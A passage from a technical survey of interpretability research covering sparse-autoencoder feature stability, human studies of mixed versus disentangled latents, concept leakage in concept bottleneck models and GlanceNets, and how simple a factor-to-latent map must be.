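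Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as recurring when another run had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features recurred in nearly all of them, and about 10 per cent in almost none. These results are more favourable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model was smaller and the autoencoders had fewer latents. All the runs also saw the same data in the same order.

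Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments 39 per cent of the time for unstable features and 11 per cent of the time for stable ones. Stable features more often covered phrases and broader meanings.

The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Even directions are too fine a unit here, because the data determine the group of features but not its individual members, as with the blocks in identifiability theory.

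Features can be made more stable, but usually with a drawback. ReLU autoencoders with a similar number of active latents had 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for Top-K. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues got a better result by collecting features from several runs, keeping those that recurred most, and training briefly from those features. This improved stability with almost no loss of accuracy, but it requires training many autoencoders to obtain one.

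### Plausible names

A feature that recurs in every run may not match any concept a person has. Autoencoders have too many latents for people to check by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from examples, then test whether the description predicts when the latent is active. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features were stable, yet the descriptions could still score highly. A latent can therefore have a convincing description even when the network has no concept behind it, a problem that the low stability revealed and the description scores alone would have missed.

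Those scores also don't test whether a person's own concept matches the latent. Varying the concept in the input, as in name transfer, would be a better test, but it requires knowing which concept to vary. When the concept is known, Mueller and colleagues recommend a supervised method such as a probe, which did better in their experiment. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, but the names given to those concepts are the hardest to check.

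## Whether mixing factors in one latent impairs human understanding

Most of the views described so far assume that people find a number harder to understand when it varies with two factors than when it varies with one. Even researchers who accept mixed coordinates look for unmixed directions to show readers. Researchers relied on this assumption, which sounds obvious, for years before anyone tested it.

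### Reading, changing, explaining and naming

The mixed code, m1 = (s + b)/2 and m2 = (s − b)/2, makes each latent harder for people to read, change, name or use in an explanation.

Suppose someone reads m1 = 0.5. The object could be large and dark (s = 0.9, b = 0.1), small and bright (s = 0.1, b = 0.9) or middling in both (s = b = 0.5). The second latent is 0.4, −0.4 and 0 for these three objects, but a reader can use it to identify the object only by knowing that size is the sum of the latents and brightness is their difference. With twenty mixed latents, recovering a single factor could require a weighted sum of all twenty.

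Changing an object is also harder. If someone raises m1 alone by 0.1, the object's size and brightness both increase by 0.1. To enlarge the object without brightening it, they have to raise both latents by the same amount. Each latent's value also limits the other's range. At m1 = 0.9, any m2 below −0.1 or above 0.1 would require a size or brightness above 1.

Mixing factors in one latent makes explanations harder to understand when they list latents with their weights, as for the classifiers in Marconato and colleagues' *GlanceNets*. For example, one classifier might score objects by size and another by brightness. The table shows how much each latent contributes to each classifier's score for the large, dark object.

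| What the classifier scores | Plain code: m1, m2 | Mixed code: m1, m2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.9) | 0.9, 0 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Brightness (0.1) | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, −0.4 |

In the plain code, only the latent for the relevant property contributes. In the mixed code, m1 has a weight of 1 in both classifiers and contributes 0.5 to both scores, so its entry in the explanation is the same whether the decision depends on size or brightness.

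A person needs examples to name a latent. Marconato and colleagues compare how many they might need when each concept is either present or absent. Three such concepts, say large, bright and round, give eight kinds of object. If each latent follows one concept, the person can change one concept at a time and see which latent changes, which takes about three examples. If the code instead assigns latent values to the eight kinds of object arbitrarily, seeing one kind reveals almost nothing about the others, and the person may have to see all eight. For n concepts, the numbers are about n and up to 2ⁿ, so ten concepts would take about 10 examples in the first case and up to 1,024 in the second.

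A jumbled map from one concept to one latent can't account for this gap, because a two-valued latent that follows one two-valued concept can only copy or reverse it. But the worst case, an arbitrary scrambling, is much more complicated than the mixed code. A program designed for linear mixing can undo the mixed code with only three labelled objects, as long as their latents don't lie on one straight line. For n factors, it needs n + 1. The exponential number of labels is therefore an argument against complicated mixing. The argument against simple mixing has to be that people can't do the program's arithmetic in their heads.

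### Factors that people already treat as one

The argument doesn't apply to factors that people already treat as one. Marconato and colleagues make an exception for map coordinates, for example, and they consider the question of which other concepts are compatible in this way to be one for psychology.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Wendell Garner distinguished *separable* properties from *integral* ones. He had people sort objects quickly by one property while another either stayed the same or varied at random. People could ignore the random variation when the properties were separable, such as the size of a circle and the tilt of a line inside it, but it slowed them down when the properties were integral, such as the brightness and saturation (vividness) of a colour.

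When people judge how similar two objects are, they tend to add up the differences if the properties are separable, but their judgements are closer to straight-line distance if the properties are integral. Objects A and C from the running example differ by 0.6 in size and 0.6 in brightness, so their added difference is 1.2 and their straight-line distance is 0.85. The mixed code turns the axes by 45° and also changes their scale. With the turn alone, the objects differ by 0 on one axis and 0.85 on the other, so the added difference drops to 0.85 while the straight-line distance stays the same.

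Rotating the axes therefore leaves straight-line distance unchanged but can change the sum of the differences along each axis. So mixing should make a code only slightly harder to understand when the properties are integral, and harder still when they are separable. Adults generally treat size and brightness as separable, so the mixed code should be hard for them.

Garner's participants looked at objects, though, and never had to interpret a list of numbers, so his results can suggest which mixtures people might tolerate but not how well people read latents. They also suggest that unmixing has limited benefits. If people struggle to attend to a colour's brightness apart from its saturation, a latent for brightness alone may not be much easier to read than a blend of the two.

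F. Gregory Ashby and colleagues studied categories that require people to combine two properties. The condition m1 > 0.5 in the mixed code defines such a category, because it picks out the objects whose size and brightness add up to more than 1. Participants sorted items such as lines that varied in length and tilt. They could learn to sort them well if told immediately after each answer whether it was right, but they usually couldn't state the rule they were following, as they usually could when the rule involved a single property. Ashby and colleagues attribute the difference to two separate learning systems, but other psychologists dispute this explanation.

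These results suggest that someone could learn to use a mixed latent without being able to name it. But the participants sorted items into two groups over hundreds of trials, with constant feedback. A person who reads an explanation usually gets no feedback and needs to know what the latent means in words. The experiments are therefore better evidence that mixing makes latents harder to name than that it makes them harder to use.

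*Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) raises the opposite problem, where one factor in the data corresponds to several human concepts. The best single latent for predicting share prices might combine public opinion, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. Even if this combination were the most independent factor in the data, three separate latents would be easier to understand. The example rests on the claim that people are very good at working out what generates images and sounds, so their concepts tend to match the generative factors in those data, but may not in other kinds. If so, experiments with images will tend to overstate how much separating the factors helps people understand other data.

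### The slider experiments

Ross and colleagues designed a task to measure how well people understand a model's latents. A participant sees a starting image, a target image, and one slider for each latent. Moving a slider changes that latent, and the decoder immediately redraws the starting image. The participant tries to match the target, while the screen shows how closely the two images agree. In the main study, the match had to reach 90 per cent, and participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected people to do better if they knew what each slider did.

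They used dSprites and a dataset of their own, Sinelines, in which each item is a curve of the form

slope × t + height + amplitude × sin(frequency × t + phase).

Both datasets had five factors, and every model had five latents. The first model's sliders controlled the true factors. The second model was a variational autoencoder, and the third was an ordinary autoencoder.

Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used two datasets and three tasks, and assigned 15 people to each combination, so 30 people did the slider task. Each of these 30 worked with all three models in random order and tried to match five targets per model. The completion rate is the share of targets they matched.

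| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |

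Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across all their studies. With so many tests, some differences would look significant by chance, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 435, which gives about 0.00011. On both datasets, the difference in completion rate between the true factors and the autoencoder is significant at this stricter threshold. The differences between the variational autoencoder and the other two models are not, as their p-values range from 0.0009 to 0.006. The variational autoencoder's middle position is probably real, because the correction is strict and the three models came in the same order on both datasets, but the study firmly establishes only the difference between the true factors and the autoencoder.

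The amount of mixing doesn't fully predict how difficult people found a model. The variational autoencoder had a DCI score of 0.40 on both datasets, yet people found it almost as hard as the autoencoder on dSprites and almost as easy as the true factors on Sinelines. Ross and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depended on which factors the model had mixed. It had mixed horizontal with vertical position on dSprites, but on Sinelines it had separated slope and height from the wave and from each other.

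A small think-aloud pilot with three graduate students supports this. With the true factors of dSprites, one participant worked out all five sliders on the first target. With the variational autoencoder, the same participant noticed that two sliders moved the shape diagonally, but found this confusing and had to experiment. This is evidence against the exception for map coordinates, under which diagonal axes should be easy to follow. But the movement was also nonlinear, so the diagonals alone may not have caused the confusion.

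### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then turned to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose generative factors nobody knows. Each of 105 online participants used one of seven models, with 15 participants per model. They had to match seven targets to at least 75 per cent, and could skip a target after 45 seconds. One model was a β-TCVAE that also received the correct digit during training and had a separate latent for it, which participants set with buttons.

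| Model | Completion rate, 5 sliders | Completion rate, 10 sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | – |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | – |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 | 0.71 |

With five sliders, the difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the labelled model narrowly misses the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.0006). The difference in accumulated error, or how far people's images were from the target over the whole attempt, is significant at that threshold. The β-TCVAE without labels is a fairer test of training for disentanglement. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 for its lead over the autoencoder, which is suggestive but far above the corrected threshold.

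The study kept only participants who matched at least one target. Among those given ten sliders, 42 per cent qualified with the autoencoder, the hardest model, compared with 88 per cent with the labelled model. The true difference between these two models is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

Ten students did the same task while thinking aloud, each using an autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and the labelled model. Only about one in five could name any given latent of the autoencoder, while all of them named at least one latent from the models trained for disentanglement. Students using the labelled model independently chose similar names, such as "thickness" and "rotation". They knew which way to move a slider if they understood it, and otherwise tried one slider after another and watched the percentage. One student found this trial and error less tiring than trying to understand the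 model, and could hold a conversation while doing it.

Nine of the ten participants found the labelled model the easiest to understand, largely because they could choose the digit directly. This advantage combines two benefits of the labels, which separated the digit from the other latents and guaranteed that one control matched a familiar concept.

### Guessing the value of one latent

The other 60 participants in the main study did a simpler task, guessing whether one of an image's latents was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either groups of images with low, medium and high values of that latent or rows of images in which only that latent changed.

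No difference between models was statistically significant after correction. On Sinelines, people who saw grouped images did better with the autoencoder (81 per cent correct) than with the true factors (65 per cent), partly because some true factors are hard to judge from still images. For example, the lowest and highest values of rotation look almost the same. The autoencoder's examples were also sometimes so alike within a group that people could answer by matching pictures. Pilot participants said they did this without trying to understand what the latent meant.

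This weakness matters because researchers often test parts of a network in a similar way. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a test in which people see nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely do, then pick which of two new images also activates it strongly. Someone could succeed by matching pictures here too, so a high score doesn't show that they could name what the neuron responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses two separate tasks to test features of vision models. Some participants click where they expect a feature to appear in a new image, and others describe the feature in words. Separating the tasks makes sense because people may recognise a property without having a word for it, as one student in the digit study reported about some β-TCVAE sliders.

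### Separating mixing from complexity

The slider studies show that some models are much easier for people to use than others, but they don't show that mixing is the reason. The autoencoders' latents may have both mixed factors and responded to them in complicated ways. People might manage a slider that changes size and brightness together at a steady rate, but not one that enlarges the object, then turns it, then shrinks it again.

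The models also differed in the range of images they could produce. People could do worse with a model that has a wider range, even if they understood none of the models. Ross and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. On the digits, the labelled model reconstructed images more accurately than the unlabelled β-TCVAE, which suggests that it had a wider range, yet people did better with it. On Sinelines, the true-factor model could reproduce every curve exactly and still had the highest completion rate. Range therefore probably doesn't account for the whole difference, but these results don't separate the effect of mixing from that of complexity.

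Ross and colleagues compared whole models, so their results support the claim about mixing only indirectly. A cleaner experiment would use the same decoder for everyone, but give one group sliders for size and brightness and another group sliders for m1 and m2 of the mixed code. Both groups could produce the same images, and the sliders would differ only in whether they mixed the factors. Repeating this with brightness and saturation would test whether Garner's distinction applies to latents.

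Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, used a similar task to study the sliders themselves. Their 138 participants changed computer-generated faces with between one and ten sliders, each of which followed one of the model's main directions of variation. Dang and colleagues removed the live agreement score because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on it alone. More sliders made the task harder. Small preview images along each slider helped people act more purposefully, but there was no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate, and they didn't always make a slider's meaning clear.

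The number of sliders can't explain the main results of Ross and colleagues, since all their models for dSprites and Sinelines had five. But the effect of slider number suggests that unmixing has a drawback if it requires more latents. Ten unmixed latents might be harder to use than five that each blend two closely related properties.

### Do separate concepts help people?

Later studies have mostly tested concepts extracted from large vision networks. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated whether they could find a meaning in 200 learned concepts and 60 of the network's own channels. They rated the learned concepts far more interpretable in both early and late layers. Some concepts with low ratings became clearer when people also saw which parts of the image had activated them. The difference in ratings between concepts and channels fits the view that a network's own coordinates are the wrong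 thing to show people. But the ratings measure whether people think they see a meaning, and the learned concepts may differ from the channels in ways other than how much they mix factors.

*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) includes three smaller studies, with 21 to 23 people each. In one, participants compared two lists of five concepts that different methods produced for the same image. A comparison like this can show which list people prefer, but not whether either list helps them understand the model.

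In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) set a harder test and got a negative result for concepts. They generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape also correlated with the kind of animal, so a classifier could learn these biases. They could change each property separately, so they knew how much the trained classifier relied on it. Changing the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of its predictions, compared with 7.1 per cent for colour and 3.9 per cent for block shape.

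They asked 240 people which properties mattered to the classifier. Each participant saw one kind of explanation:

- a plain grid of images, sorted by the classifier's score
- five automatically discovered concepts, each with example images and highlighted regions
- sequences in which an image gradually changed so that the classifier's score rose or fell

People who saw the plain grid did better than those who saw the concepts. So even if a concept is easy to recognise, it may not help people work out what a model does any better than examples of its decisions would.

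The result is weaker evidence about unmixed latents. The concepts came from a general method for splitting up a layer's activations, and that method doesn't ensure that each concept tracks only one property. Their correlations with the classifier's score were also low, between 0.21 and 0.34. A fairer test would give one group of people latents known to track legs, colour and shape separately, and another group latents that mix these properties.

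The gradually changing images did about as well as the grid overall, and helped people identify some properties more accurately. These images follow a single direction that can change legs, colour and shape at once. This mixed direction is useful for finding out what a decision depends on, because properties that change steadily along it are likely to affect the classifier's decision. It is less useful for finding out how much each property contributed, and separate latents should be better for that.

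## Whether leaked information changes what a concept means

People in the slider studies had to work out what each latent meant. *Concept bottleneck models* avoid this step because their designers name the latents before training. They label images with concepts, train one latent to match each concept, and have the model predict its final answer from those latents alone. But a latent can match its concept on every labelled image and still carry information about something else. Researchers call this *concept leakage*, and they disagree about what causes it and how much it matters.

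### Predicting through named concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave these models their usual form in 2020. An encoder g turns an image x into concept latents, and a predictor h turns the latents into a label y:

m = g(x), y = h(m).

If the label is a bird's species, one latent might stand for black wings and another for medium size. Each latent usually lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's confidence that the concept is present. There are three ways to train the two parts. In *independent* training, h learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, h learns from the outputs of g, which is trained first. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to reduce a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and the final label.

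Users can also correct a latent by hand. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. The radiologist's answer replaces the model's value, and h makes a new prediction.

Leakage can make such corrections go wrong. Suppose the latent for "large" is 0.9L + 0.1b, where L is 1 for large objects and 0 for small ones, and b is brightness from 0 to 1. Large objects always score at least 0.9 and small ones at most 0.1, so the latent identifies large objects perfectly. But it also reveals brightness, since a value of 0.03 can only come from a small object with b = 0.3. A flexible predictor could use this latent to decide whether an object is bright. Now suppose the encoder mistakes a large, dim object for a small one and outputs 0.03. A user corrects the latent to 1, which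 is the value for a large object with brightness 1. The predictor's answer then changes from "dim" to "bright", although the user only meant to correct the size.

### Odd and even digits

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained two latents, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5", and froze them. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two latents. The images for this task included no 4s or 5s, and half of them showed odd digits. The correct answer to both concept questions was therefore always "no", so a network given the true concept labels could only guess, and would be right 50 per cent of the time. The network given the latents was right 69 per cent of the time.

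The latents helped because they contained more information than a yes or a no. The model's confidence that an image shows a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a higher score, even if the model gives both a very low probability of being a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that both latents correlated with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most (−0.72 and −0.67). Those positions alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

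This makes it risky to draw conclusions from a latent's usefulness. A latent for "increased tremors" may help predict Parkinson's disease even if the tremors themselves have little to do with the disease in that dataset.

Even meaningless concepts leaked information. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images and labelling everything on one side of a boundary "true". They then predicted whether the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 were odd or even, using either yes-or-no values for these concepts or the continuous latents.

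| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, yes-or-no values | Accuracy, continuous latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99 per cent. With enough latents, most of the image gets through the bottleneck, whatever the concepts are.

In these tests the concept latents were trained without regard to the final task. Joint training can reward the encoder for leaking information, especially if the designers have left out a concept that matters. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They gave the model labelled latents for the signs of only two of the numbers. Those two signs determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ either answer is equally likely, so predictions based on them alone can be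 at most 75 per cent accurate. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two signs alone give an AUC of 0.875, but the model's was 0.999. Each of its two latents also predicted the missing third sign, with an AUC of about 0.75.

An extra, unlabelled latent didn't consistently pick up the missing sign, and the two labelled latents still leaked information about it. Some leakage remained even when the model had labels for all three signs. Each latent predicted its own sign almost perfectly, but it also predicted the other two with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, even though the signs were independent.

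### What lets the information through

Marton Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to continuous concept values. In their example, a model must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur", which both animals have. Yes-or-no values can't distinguish them, but a continuous latent can carry extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also traces leakage to the use of probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. This explanation fits the latent 0.9L + 0.1b, because rounding it to 0 or 1 removes the brightness information.

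Rounding doesn't always prevent leaks, though. If a detector for 4s mistakes some 9s for 4s, then in a collection without 4s, its "yes" reveals that the digit is odd. Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that yes-or-no values can leak, citing the 78 per cent accuracy they got from 100 random concepts. This is weaker evidence, because correct answers to 100 questions about an image can reveal a great deal about it even if each latent carries only its own concept.

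In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues instead attribute leakage to testing a model on data unlike its training data. When they repeated the digit experiment, they trained the concept latents only on 4s and 5s, so nothing in training determined how the latents should respond to a 7. More labelled 4s and 5s would not have helped, and they argue that extra labels can even increase leakage. If the factors that vary in training depend on the ones that stay fixed, latents that match the varying factors more closely also carry more information about the fixed ones.

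But latents can also leak when the training and test examples come from the same source, as they did in the experiment with the missing sign.

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 framework therefore gives a more general account, in which leakage is a failure of content-style separation: the latents people are supposed to read respond to factors that should not affect them. This account covers unfamiliar digits, the missing sign and the detector that confuses 9s with 4s. They present it as an alternative to Havasi's explanation, but the two are compatible, because continuous values, unfamiliar images and joint training are possible causes of the failed separation.

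### Leakage as excess accuracy

To measure leakage, Marconato and colleagues choose a label that the readable latents should not be able to predict. Let m be those latents, and let U be the factors they should not carry. The label Y depends only on U, and the experimenter sets U by intervention, so that it is independent of the readable concepts. Leakage is the improvement in the best possible prediction when the latents are available:

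Λ = max over q of E[log q(Y | x)] − max over r of E[log r(Y)].

Here q predicts Y from the latents that the encoder computes for image x, while r knows only how common each label is. They prove that

I(m; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(U; Y).

The upper bound holds because the latents come from the image, and the image contains information about Y only through U. If the encoder adds no noise, Λ equals the lower bound.

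For the mixed code, m1 = (s + b)/2, we name m1 "size" and let Y be whether the brightness is above 0.5. The best guess is "bright" whenever m1 is above 0.5, which is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without m1. The leakage is 0.36 bits, and the upper bound is 1 bit. In the plain and shuffled codes, m1 doesn't depend on brightness, so Λ = 0. The shuffled code is still unreadable, so zero leakage doesn't guarantee that a latent is understandable.

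Marconato and colleagues also claim that Λ can be zero only if the latents carry no information about U. This is wrong. They derive it from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which they give as I(m; Y) ≥ I(m; U). The error is in the 2023 preprint and in the version that Marconato and colleagues later published in a journal. Since m can be informative about Y only by being informative about U, the inequality runs the other way:

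I(m; Y) ≤ I(m; U).

A counterexample shows why the direction matters. Suppose a shape can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps to the left or right of the centre, with all eight positions equally likely, and a latent named "size" contains the distance from the centre. If Y is whether the shape is on the left or the right, the latent doesn't help predict Y, so Λ = 0, even though the latent carries 2 of the 3 bits needed to specify the position. If Y is instead whether the shape is more than two steps from the centre, the same latent predicts Y perfectly, and Λ is 1 bit, the maximum for this label.

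They separately prove the converse, that latents carrying no information about U have zero leakage for every label. A positive score therefore proves that the latents carry information about U that they shouldn't, but a score of zero rules out leakage only for the label tested. To rule it out for every label, a researcher would have to estimate I(m; U) itself or, if U has only a few possible values, test a separate yes-or-no label for each one, such as "is the shape two steps to the left?"

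### GlanceNets

The model that gave *GlanceNets* its name is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. Its latents fall into two groups. The classifier uses only the named concepts, while the remaining latents help to reconstruct the image. Training maximises

E[log p(x | m) + log p(y | m_J)] − β · KL( q(m | x) ‖ p(m | y) ),

where m_J stands for the named latents. A further term penalises named latents that differ from their concept labels. The prior p(m | y) has a separate bell curve for each class, and the centre of each curve serves as that class's prototype.

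After training, the model rejects a new image if its latents lie too far from every prototype or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. Marconato and colleagues set the threshold for each test to accept 95 per cent of the training images. In their illustration, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because its latents are too far from both prototypes, and an 8 because the reconstruction is poor.

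The GlanceNets paper tested alignment separately from leakage. It compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), with concept labels for between 1 and 100 per cent of the training images. It measured alignment with the linear version of DCI disentanglement. GlanceNets had better alignment scores in 13 of 15 comparisons, by up to 15 percentage points on dSprites, and similar accuracy in 14. For CelebA, the paper used only ten attributes that the bottleneck models could learn well, so the result may not extend to harder concepts.

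For the leakage tests, they trained the latents on restricted data, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to a task for which the latents should not have contained the necessary information. One task was the odd-or-even test, with latents trained on 4s and 5s. The other used dSprites shapes that varied in form, size and rotation during training but stayed near the centre, and the test label depended only on position. Leakage is 2 · |accuracy − ½|, so 0 means guessing and 100 per cent means perfect prediction.

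| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet with rejection | about 2% | negligible |

Without rejection, the GlanceNet leaked at least as much as the bottleneck model. On dSprites, its latents for shape, size and rotation could predict a label about position with 99 per cent accuracy.

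The low scores in the last row come mostly from how Marconato and colleagues handled rejected images. They gave each one a random label, which is right half the time and so counts as no leakage. In the digit test, the model rejected about 85 per cent of the images. Even if the other 15 per cent had leaked as much as before, the total would have dropped from 30 to 4.5 per cent without any change in the latents. On dSprites, the model rejected nearly everything. Yet plots of its latents show the two classes well separated, which Marconato and colleagues take as a sign of substantial leakage.

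Rejecting unfamiliar images is often sensible. A model that has only seen 4s and 5s should not explain a 7 in terms of them. But the paper's title calls the models "leak-proof", which describes the whole system, including its rejection step. That step does not protect anyone who reads the latents directly or uses them in another program.

### Why aligned latents leaked

Marconato and colleagues also prove that aligned latents cannot leak. Under D1, a readable latent depends only on its own concept, so it carries no information about U, and Λ must be 0. This seems to conflict with the GlanceNets that had full concept labels and still leaked 98 per cent.

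The two results are consistent because D1 can hold for one set of images and fail for another. The shapes hardly moved in training, so a latent could track size perfectly even if the encoder hadn't learned to ignore position. When the test moved the shapes to places where the encoder had never seen one, the latents changed. They were no longer aligned on those images, so the theorem didn't apply. The alignment scores don't contradict this, since they came from other models, trained and tested on images in which position varied.

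Marconato and colleagues connect this failure with work by Milton Montero and colleagues, who found that disentanglement methods often fail on combinations of factors that were missing from the training data. This is a milder kind of novelty. For example, a model might have been trained on squares everywhere but hearts only on the left, so a heart on the right is new even though the shape and the position are both familiar. If each latent followed one factor, the new combination should cause no trouble. It often does, which suggests that a high disentanglement score on familiar combinations doesn't establish that the encoder handles each factor separately.

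So a claim that latents are aligned is incomplete unless it specifies the images. By the theorem, leakage on a set of images proves that the latents are not aligned on that set. But the theorem can't be used to predict that a model with good alignment scores will be free of leakage on new data.

### Leakage by design

Λ assumes that the readable concepts should say nothing about the label. In most applications they should say something, and concepts are often correlated with each other too. Espinosa Zarlenga sets out two definitions, which Parisini and colleagues, among others, had used in 2025, that allow for this. If mᵢ is the latent for concept Cᵢ, there is

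- inter-concept leakage if I(mᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)
- task leakage if I(mᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In both cases, the latent is more informative than the true concept label would be. So if large toys tend to be bright, a latent for size may reveal something about brightness without leaking, as long as it reveals no more than the size itself does. These quantities have to be estimated, which is hard when a concept has many continuous latents. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also approaches the problem through information theory.

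*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels. One remedy it describes is a side channel, which lets the model predict the label from the image as well as from the concepts, so the concept latents no longer have to encode information that the concepts leave out. Another is to model images, concepts and labels jointly, with a single score for how well they fit together. The survey says this reduces leakage and improves predictions.

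Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a form of leakage, but thinks some leakage is worth having. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. For example, a model can't recognise reptiles reliably if nobody labelled scales. He calls leakage *benign* if the representation contains whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts, and also keeps each concept in its own component, the part that a user's correction changes.

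To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective:

L_int = average prediction error when every concept is set to its true value.

The predictor then has to use corrected concepts well, and can get only the remaining information from elsewhere. He hypothesizes that networks will also learn to keep concepts in their own components, because this is simpler than encoding the same information twice, and some of his experiments support this.

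He tested the idea on photographs of birds, with labels for only 22 concepts. He compared a model that had 500 unnamed latents in addition to the named ones with an independently trained bottleneck model without the unnamed latents.

| | Bottleneck model | Model with 500 extra latents and L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The larger model also improved when users corrected its concepts, while some leaky models trained without L_int hardly responded to corrections. For each species, he listed the five latents with the greatest weight in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 entries on average, about as many as the lists from two bottleneck models with different random starts. Without L_int, the lists shared only 2.0 entries on average. He concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

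These results are good evidence that leakage needn't stop corrections from working, but weaker evidence about meaning. Concept AUC measures whether a latent predicts its own concept, and the latent 0.9L + 0.1b would get a perfect score while revealing the exact brightness. The comparison of weights covers only five of the 522 latents, and the others may together matter a great deal. Accuracy rose by 26 percentage points because the model had information that the 22 concepts lack, so an explanation that lists only named concepts leaves out much of the information behind the gain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that the bottleneck model can't explain everything either when concepts are missing.

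Espinosa Zarlenga's disagreement with Marconato and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because leaked information can be in two places. If it is inside the number called "size", that number no longer means only size, and someone who reads or corrects it can be misled. If it is in separate, unnamed latents, "size" can still mean only size, though the explanation is incomplete. Marconato and colleagues allow unnamed latents only for reconstructing the image, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga also lets the predictor use them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. A radiologist who wants to add a finding to the model's evidence may not mind, but one who wants to check why the model made its diagnosis needs to know how much of the diagnosis came from unnamed latents.

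## How simple the map from factor to latent must be

A latent can be unmixed and free of leakage but still unreadable, as in the shuffled code. Most researchers therefore also want it to respond to its factor in a simple way, though they set different standards for simplicity.

### Four standards

In the table, g is the factor, m is the latent, and a is not zero.

| Standard | Maps it allows | Example | What labelled examples reveal |
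|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | m = a · g | Metres to centimetres | One example fixes the map |
| Linear | m = a · g + c | Celsius to Fahrenheit | Two examples fix the map |
| Monotonic | Any map that always rises or always falls | m = s¹⁰ | Examples give upper and lower limits for new cases |
| Predictable | Any map whose effect a particular person can anticipate | The height of a clock hand's tip over an hour | Depends on the person |

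Every rescaling is linear, and every linear map is monotonic. The predictability standard doesn't fit into this order, because it can exclude a monotonic map whose values nobody can predict and allow a map that rises and falls, like the height of the clock hand.

A monotonic map is enough to read a factor from a latent. Suppose someone has recorded the latent's value for objects of size 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the latent always rises with size, its value for any new object in that range falls between two recorded values, so the person knows the object's size to within 0.1, however curved the map is.

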